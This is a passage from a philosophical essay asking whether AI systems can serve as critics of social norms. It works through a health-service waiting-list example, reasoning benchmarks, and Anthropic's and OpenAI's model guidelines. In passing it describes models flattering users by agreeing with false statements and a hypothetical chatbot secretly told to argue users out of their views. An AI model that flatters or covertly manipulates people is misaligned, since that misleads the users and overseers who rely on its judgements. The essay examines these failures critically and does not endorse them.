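The model also identified a conflict between the prediction, which relied on an analogy with social media, and one of Carrigan's own chapters, where he wrote that the economics of the two were different. This is internal criticism of a text, and finding the conflict in about 200,000 words is impressive. Carrigan found the results "slightly devastating". But he chose which results to publish, and his account doesn't show how often the model makes equally plausible objections that are mistaken. Recognizing that an explanation can't fail also doesn't establish which explanation is true.

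None of this tests whether a model can explain why a social practice goes wrong. A direct test could give a model the records from before a real reform and ask what the reform would change, using cases whose outcome the model couldn't have read about. An internal critic would predict that better compliance closes the gap between norms and practice, while an immanent critic would predict that the gap reopens. If a model regularly predicted which critic was right, there would be some reason to trust it on this task.

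### Proposing a better norm

If the promise of care by need rewards people for displaying need, the service might replace it with a duty to look for need. Nurses would visit older people in districts that send few patients, instead of waiting for them to ask. Alternatively, the service could hold a lottery among everyone whose score is above 40, so scoring further above 40 would not get anyone treated sooner. But the visits would use money that could pay for operations, and under a lottery some people in severe pain would wait behind others in less pain.

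No record of waiting times shows which of these proposals is the right choice. Researchers have the same difficulty when they test models on proposals that have no checkable answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experienced people's judgement as the standard instead. It concerns research proposals in AI safety, so it is only indirect evidence about norms.

The proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Discussing the scores and dropping those the researchers weren't confident about raised their estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preferences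 for these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at other work, scored near chance. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results. Models may do better when the proposals answer different questions. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 such pairs, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when the proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one fits it.

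Choosing a norm could be easier than this, because models have read far more moral argument than research proposals in AI safety. It could also be harder, because people who disagree about the lottery may disagree about what fairness is, whereas the researchers broadly agreed on what a good proposal should achieve. Keeping only the cases people agree on would exclude many of the cases for which anyone wants a critic.

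Models do better at judging arguments, which is a large part of defending a norm. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that evidence can't easily settle. The largest contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, AI safety and related subjects. A model's score on it is the correlation between its ratings of the arguments and the experts' ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Another test checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate "home visits will shorten waits and save money" as more likely than "home visits will shorten waits". The third test is on decision theory, and the best models have almost mastered it.

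Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the combined index in August 2026, with 73.6 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the highest possible score. Noise in the human ratings puts the practical ceiling at about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the ceiling on judging arguments in about a year. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, but where other people also rated them, the human raters agreed with each other much more than the models agreed with them.

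These results suggest that a model could already help the health service by criticizing each proposal and sorting serious objections from weak ones. They give much less support for letting it choose between the proposals. Neither TASTE nor the index requires a model to propose a norm for a society, or to say whether hospitals should look for need or draw lots. A model could also rate every objection to the lottery as an expert would and still give too little weight to the man in severe pain who draws a bad number.

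## Would people have reason to accept an AI system as a critic of their norms?

Suppose an AI critic does all of this well. It reads the charter, compares patients with equal scores, and concludes that poorer people in pain are waiting behind richer people who are better at describing their pain. The board of the health service could find no errors in the figures and still object that a computer program has no right to tell hospitals what they owe their patients.

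The board is questioning the critic's *standing*, meaning its entitlement to an answer from the people it criticises. People often lack standing to make criticisms that are true. A man who cheats on his taxes may be right that his neighbour should pay hers. She may fairly tell him to mind his own business, but she still ought to pay. Likewise, an AI system could lack any entitlement to an answer from the board and still give the board a good reason to change how it allocates operations.

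### Does a critic have to take part?

An internal critic needs very little standing, because her audience can check her premises. The Carnegie Corporation wanted a fresh view of American race relations, so it looked abroad for someone to study them and chose Gunnar Myrdal, a Swede. White Americans could check whether Black citizens were able to vote in Mississippi without accepting him as one of their own. Likewise, if an AI system points out that a hospital has broken its 26-week guarantee, the board can check the claim by reading the guarantee and counting the weeks.

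Immanent critique seems to ask for more. In his 1843 letter to Ruge, Marx described the task of their journal as the age's "self-clarification" about its struggles and wishes, which sounds like something people have to do for themselves. Jaeggi holds a similar view. She thinks, as Stahl (2024) explains in *Oppressive Forms of Life*, that a problem from outside becomes a crisis only if a form of life in some way accepts the challenge. Unemployment is a crisis for a country organised around paid work partly because its members believe that people should earn their place. So the critic has to diagnose their understanding of themselves too, and they have to go through the learning process that resolves the crisis themselves.

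Critical theorists didn't always give participants this role. According to *Critique and cognitive capacities* (Hörnqvist, 2021), until the 1980s some of the most influential, including Adorno and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, worked as outside observers. The people concerned had no say in whether the criticism was acceptable. These theorists described very well how power keeps people in their place, but they had trouble explaining how anyone could change this. After Honneth described this impasse in 1988, theorists paid more attention to the judgement of ordinary people. Luc Boltanski, who broke with Bourdieu, studied how people justify themselves in everyday disputes, such as those after a minor traffic accident.

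Even after this turn, Honneth thinks that capitalism can damage people's ability to reflect on their own beliefs, so participants can still be wrong. Hörnqvist adds that much of what participants know about the social world consists of skills and habits rather than beliefs. A hospital receptionist may see from the way a man gets out of his chair that he has understated his pain, although she has never put this knowledge into words. Critics who work only from documents, as AI systems usually do, will miss such knowledge.

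A rule that only participants may criticise would have barred Marx from criticising the mills. He never worked in one, and he lived partly on money from Friedrich Engels, whose family co-owned a cotton firm in Manchester. Much of his evidence about working hours came from government factory inspectors, who weren't mill hands either. But a mill hand could check what he wrote against her own working week. Immanent critique seems to require that participants can test a diagnosis against their experience and act on it as their own, whoever first made it.

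### When some participants have no say

Leaving the test to participants raises the question of which participants. Stahl calls a form of life *oppressive* if it unjustly disadvantages some of its members and also undermines their ability to take part equally in interpreting what its practices are for. His example is the traditional family, whose members may understand it as supporting everyone according to need, while the men receive more of the support whether or not they need it. This is unjust by the family's own standard. It becomes oppressive if the structure of the family prevents the women from making the family deal with the problem. Such a form of life can last a long time without a crisis, because the people who would call it a crisis have little influence over what counts as one.

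Stahl describes two ways this happens. Sometimes people know something is wrong, but nobody takes up what they say. They may face violence or poverty, or prejudice may lead others to believe them less than they deserve, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *testimonial injustice*. They may also be isolated, so each complaint looks like a personal misfortune. In the health service, a woman from a poor district says she can't climb her stairs, and her doctor assumes she is exaggerating. A hundred women might have the same experience without knowing about one another.

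In other cases, the people who suffer lack the facts or concepts to describe what is happening to them, as the women at Cornell did before they had a name for sexual harassment. They may still have a vague sense that something is unjust, and Stahl thinks a critic can treat that sense as evidence.

If Jaeggi's critic takes her standard from how people interpret their practice, and a privileged group controls that interpretation, she may find no contradiction to criticise. Stahl considers several replies to this problem. One is that oppressive forms of life may be fragile because they can't use what their subordinate members know. Another is that modern Western societies claim to promote individual freedom, so critics of any practice within them can appeal to that wider commitment.

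His most ambitious reply is that no group can have sole authority over what a norm means. If the men in a family could never be wrong about what "according to need" requires, their word would be a command, and the women could not treat it as a norm. So people who share a norm have to grant one another at least some authority to challenge how they apply it. Stahl still thinks these replies are too weak, even together, because a husband can admit in principle that his wife might correct him and yet never conclude that she has.

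Stahl concludes that immanent critics have to choose between two strategies. They can side openly with the people who have no say, help them develop their own understanding of the practice, and stop trying to convince those who benefit from it. Or they can work out what the excluded people would object to if nothing distorted the discussion. He admits that the second strategy is circular, because critics need a moral standpoint to decide what counts as a distortion, and that standpoint is what they wanted to justify.

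An AI critic could be useful to someone following the partisan strategy. It could go through thousands of complaints, find the hundred women who can't climb their stairs, and suggest a description of what they have in common. The women would then decide whether the description fits. The AI system wouldn't need standing with the board, because the women would present the complaint themselves, and a health service owes its patients an answer.

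The strategy of imagining an undistorted discussion is riskier for an AI system. The critic has to speak for people who haven't spoken, and a language model can produce moving testimony from an imaginary widow in a poor district within seconds. The board could then feel that it had listened to such widows without meeting any. The testimony might also be biased toward majority views. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, reports the argument that models trained on large text collections tend to absorb majority standards and play down marginal points of view. People who have no say in interpreting a practice have probably written less of the text about it.

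### Can an optimised system respond to norms?

Some philosophers of AI think the problem is more fundamental than the training text. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system built to maximise a score can be governed by norms. If she is right, a language model that calls a practice unfair is like a recording of a witness, which may be accurate but does not have the witness's obligation to tell the truth.

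Sarma thinks that a system governed by norms must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can justify crossing them, and to stop when it is about to cross one. The stop has to work like the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a stove, rather than follow from further reasoning, because that reasoning may also be faulty and would need another check, which would need another.

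Sarma argues that the usual way of training language models rules out both capacities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences as a single score, and developers train the model to produce answers with high scores. Because the score combines accuracy, politeness and safety, the model can trade one for another. If accuracy contributes 100 points, Sarma says, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. It also can't refuse on principle, because a refusal is just another answer with a high score. As evidence, she cites the tendency of such models to agree with users' false statements.

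That tendency would be a serious fault in a critic, but the argument about the scale doesn't work. Suppose accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can never earn more than 50. Every accurate answer then scores at least 100 and every inaccurate one at most 50, so the system never scores higher by pleasing the user with a falsehood. Pleasing the user can outweigh accuracy on a single scale only if it can earn more points. Sarma can reply that such a system still avoids falsehoods because they score badly, not because they are forbidden. Her objection is then about the system's reason for avoiding falsehoods, and she can no longer infer from the scale alone that it will tell them to please the user.

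She also has to explain why her argument doesn't apply to people, since evolution selected their ancestors for reproductive success. She answers that evolution produced creatures that follow their own internal logic and don't calculate their reproductive success from moment to moment. A defender of AI systems can say much the same about them. Training adjusts a model according to a score, but the finished model normally doesn't use that score when it answers a question. Its behavior depends on the mechanisms that training produced. Researchers would have to examine the inside of models to learn whether any of these mechanisms works like a scruple, because they can't determine that in advance from the mathematics of training.

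Even if Sarma is right, an AI critic could still be quite useful. A recording can show that a police officer lied even though it can't testify, and an internal critic needs little more than this kind of evidence. Sarma herself recommends treating a model's output as a hypothesis that people have to investigate, which rules out simply obeying an AI critic.

She also warns that when organisations give people more AI output to check in less time, the checkers stop exercising judgement and start looking for superficial signs of quality. A health service board that received three hundred criticisms a week from an AI critic would probably approve or reject them by their headings.

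### Approval and reasons

An immanent critic must be able to call a norm defective even when nearly everyone approves of it. In 2024, Rathje gave a reason to doubt that language models could do this. People grow up surrounded by custom and peer pressure, but their elders also explain why some things are wrong, and many people develop what he calls an "ethical compass" that lets them break with a harmful culture. He argued that the developers of language models imitated only part of this upbringing. The models learned a culture from text and then received social feedback on their actions, but nobody explicitly taught them why some actions are wrong.

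The claim about teaching is now out of date. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has shifted from listing rules towards teaching its models how to think. The company now trains Claude partly on a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Rathje also left open whether a moral compass could emerge without anyone designing it. Models are, after all, trained on the writings of abolitionists and suffragettes as well as those of their opponents.

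But reading a reason doesn't guarantee acting on it. A schoolboy can recite why bullying is wrong and still join in when his friends are watching. Evidence that models tend to side with whoever is telling the story suggests that approval still influences them. That influence would make an AI critic too gentle with the people who use it. The board's assistant might reassure the board, for example, while the patients' assistant encouraged the patients.

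This is a reason not to trust present systems very far, but it concerns their reliability rather than their standing as critics. Researchers can measure how often a model gives way to a bad argument or ignores a good one, and developers can try to reduce both failures. The problem is not unique to machines, since many human advisers also tell boards what they want to hear.

### Who can take part in moral discourse?

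Another objection would apply even to a reliable model. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could approve of it as a participant in a real discussion, so it isn't enough for one person to work out alone what the others would say. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues on this basis that chatbots produce communication without being partners in it.

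According to Habermas, people who talk in order to reach an understanding claim that what they say is true, that it is right by norms they could justify, and that they mean it. Monti says each of these claims depends on a relation the speaker has to the natural world, to a social world shared with others, or to her own inner life. A nurse who says "this list is unfair to Mrs Hall" has seen Mrs Hall walk, works under the same rules as her colleagues, and can show by what she does next that she means it. Monti thinks a chatbot has none of these relations and that its claims derive from those of the people who wrote its training text.

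He also argues that a chatbot can't question the rules it works under. If its developers ban a word, it can't use the word, contest the ban or revise it. And when a patient changes her mind after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot hasn't opened its own convictions to question in return.

The example of the banned word is too strong. Current chatbots can explain what is wrong with a rule while following it, much as a civil servant can, though they can't change the rule or, unlike the civil servant, resign over it. The point about convictions is better. *Immanent Critique as Self-Transformative Practice* describes a critic who puts her own standard at risk, so that the people she criticises may change her mind. A chatbot may concede a point to a patient and later argue against it with somebody else, with no memory of the first conversation. A system with a lasting memory could do better, but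 its developers would still decide which lessons it kept.

Monti's argument therefore gives a good reason not to count an AI system as one of the parties whose agreement makes a norm valid. A minister who tested the lottery on ten thousand simulated patients would not have obtained any real patient's consent. But it doesn't follow that the parties should ignore what an AI system contributes. People sometimes learn from an anonymous pamphlet, even though they can't question its author or judge the author's sincerity. If they find its argument sound, they can repeat it in their own names and answer for it themselves.

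### A diagnosis from outside

A case from a London teaching hospital in the 1950s shows how this can happen with an outsider's analysis. The hospital was having trouble training its nurses and asked the Tavistock Institute, a research organisation, for help. In a study she reported in 1960, the psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies interviewed dozens of nurses and found that the hospital organised their work in ways that protected them from anxiety. Each nurse performed a few tasks for many patients, moved often between wards, and might refer to a patient as "the liver in bed 10".

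Menzies argued that these habits made the distress worse. They deprived nurses of the satisfaction of looking after a patient and seeing them recover, which had drawn many of them to the work. About a third of the students left before they qualified. Menzies didn't use the term, but this comes close to what Jaeggi calls a practical contradiction, because following the hospital's rules for managing distress left nurses less able to cope with it.

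Menzies had never been a nurse there, but a student who read her report could ask whether it explained her own dread of going to work. If it did, the student had a reason to take the report seriously that didn't depend on who Menzies was. This fits well with O'Connor's view that a critique gets its force from people's practical interests, because the student's interest in bearable work was enough to give her that reason.

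An AI system could offer a diagnosis, and participants could test it, in the same way. They would need to compare it with knowledge the system lacks and be free to reject it. They would also need time, which nurses seldom have. Even after testing a diagnosis, people might not act on it. Menzies reported that the hospital changed rather little, and thought that the same anxieties made its staff resist reform.

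Unlike an AI system, Menzies also had a personal reputation that would have suffered if she had misled the hospital that had invited her or the nurses who had confided in her. A patients' association could partly make up for this by publishing an AI system's diagnosis under the association's name, because the board would then know whom to ask for a correction.

### Systems that already work inside practices

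AI systems may no longer be outsiders, because they now draft referral letters, sort job applications and tutor schoolchildren. A system that takes notes in a thousand medical consultations might detect before anyone else does that patients from certain districts all describe their pain in the same rehearsed phrases.

But a note-taking system can do work within a practice without taking part in it as Jaeggi's participants do. Participants understand what they are doing, hold each other to norms and live with the results, such as a wait for a hip operation, which the system will never face. Its position within the practice gives it knowledge that a critic could use. That position may also give the board a reason for suspicion, if the company that supplies the note-taking system sells a rival to the scoring system being criticised.

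Perhaps standing doesn't depend on what a critic is like. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer to solve practical problems. They point out that communities have already conferred parts of it on ships and on a river. Nobody had to decide whether these were conscious. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, because its owners may be out of reach. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, which gave legal form to the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor.

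If Leibo and colleagues are right, a health service could give an AI critic one right from the bundle. For example, it could require the board to reply in writing within thirty days to any criticism the system files, without giving the system a vote or the power to change a score. This seems workable. Many governments require the responsible ministers to answer auditors' reports because the answers are useful.

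Someone would have to decide which system received this right, and the people who run a practice would probably have the most influence over the choice. This brings back Stahl's problem, since a board could pick a critic that always found its waiting lists fair. Giving patients' groups a share in the choice would help. But a rule that the board must reply to the critic wouldn't give the board a reason to think that the critic's proposed norm is right.

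### What developers permit

An AI critic's developers decide what it may say, whatever standing people might grant it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. The models don't always comply, but the documents indicate which kinds of criticism the companies want to encourage.

In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people disagree about morality. But on contested political and social questions, it asks for professional reticence, as Lawfare notes. By default, Claude should present the different sides fairly and not volunteer its own opinion, much as a doctor wouldn't tell her patients how to vote.

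Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also distinguishes inquiry from conduct. Claude may reach new and controversial conclusions when it reasons about ethics, but it should keep a strong default of acting conventionally. If its reasoning conflicts seriously with basic values most people share, it should suspect the reasoning. If Claude ever sees further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too.

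These rules leave plenty of room for internal critique, since whether a hospital has missed its own guarantee is mostly a matter of fact. They also leave room for immanent critique as inquiry. If a nurse asks whether scoring patients by need defeats its own purpose, Claude could give her a full argument that it does. But Claude isn't supposed to campaign for a lottery, and still less to change patients' scores because it has concluded that the scoring is unjust. An abolitionist in 1750 might have found this caution stifling, but the basic values Anthropic has in mind include opposition to cruelty and exploitation, so they would have supported her case as well as restraining her.

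Claude may also refuse to help with something. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it should then be a "transparent conscientious objector", open about not helping, but it need not give its reasons. An objection without reasons is a protest, and the people who receive it may not learn which norm Claude objects to.

OpenAI gives more of the initiative to the user. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, or users. Models shouldn't pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, and OpenAI defends this by appealing to people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, "without promoting any particular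 agenda".

A patient could therefore ask ChatGPT for the best case against the scoring system and expect to get it. Internal critique fits these rules easily, particularly since OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). If a manager asked how to publicise the fact that all patients wait equally long, a model that followed this guidance well would point out that they don't. Immanent critique is also possible, but only as part of the user's project. A critic like the one in Marx's letter, who joins a party and forces it beyond its own aims, would have the kind of agenda that OpenAI rules out.

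The two companies thus permit similar criticism but picture the critic differently. Anthropic describes something like a discreet professional with moral views, and OpenAI something closer to an assistant with no cause of its own. Both have a good reason for restraint, because a popular chatbot can press an odd opinion on many millions of people in private, whereas a human critic with the same opinion reaches a few thousand readers, who can also read her opponents. Monti fears that whoever controls such systems could gradually change the words people use to understand their own needs, and he regards this as a form of domination.

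A model that withholds its opinions still expresses values when it decides which questions are contested, so reticence doesn't remove the danger. Lawfare calls the values in Anthropic's document "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) because they centre on individual privacy, autonomy and wellbeing. A model with these values might tell a mother in a close-knit village that she is neglecting herself, and present this external critique as her own community's belief. The advice might still be good, but she should be able to see that it comes from the model's values.

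Publishing an AI system's rules helps give people reason to accept it as a critic. OpenAI presents its *Model Spec* (2025) partly as a public reference point that people can use to criticise its approach. In it, the company promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Anyone who catches a model doing either can hold the company to that promise, which makes the developers themselves a suitable target for internal critique.

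### Being persuaded and having a reason

People may accept an AI critic's conclusions long before anyone settles whether they should. Suppose a charity replaces its canvassers with a chatbot and three times as many people donate.

The donations would matter because someone who gives money after a conversation has treated a consideration as a reason for acting, which goes beyond answering a survey. A system this persuasive could therefore also give a norm practical authority, even if the norm were bad. The chatbot's success wouldn't show that the charity deserved the money, and if a system persuaded a town to replace waiting lists with a lottery, that wouldn't show that the lottery was fair.

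Suppose somebody secretly instructs a chatbot to oppose whatever its user thinks about the lottery. If it turns supporters against the lottery and opponents in favour of it, at most one group has moved in the right direction. The size of the shift therefore doesn't show whether the lottery is a good idea. Likewise, a system that can persuade the board not to score patients might just as easily have persuaded it to do so.

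The secrecy is also a fault, because Stahl's definition of social critique excludes manipulation. A patient who doesn't know that her chatbot is arguing with her can't ask it for evidence or take its arguments to someone who disagrees.

Open persuasion respects people more, but it raises a problem when the persuader is very good. People normally treat finding an argument convincing as some evidence that it is sound. That evidence is weaker if the speaker, like a skilled barrister, could have made a bad argument just as convincing. So as AI systems get better at persuasion, an AI critic's success in convincing people becomes weaker evidence that its criticism is sound.

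Someone who finds the system's argument convincing can put it in her own words, check the facts it depends on, and ask the same system for the case against it. If she finds both cases equally convincing, she has learned how well the system argues but little about the lottery. She would learn more about the lottery by talking to someone in severe pain who would have to wait longer because of it.
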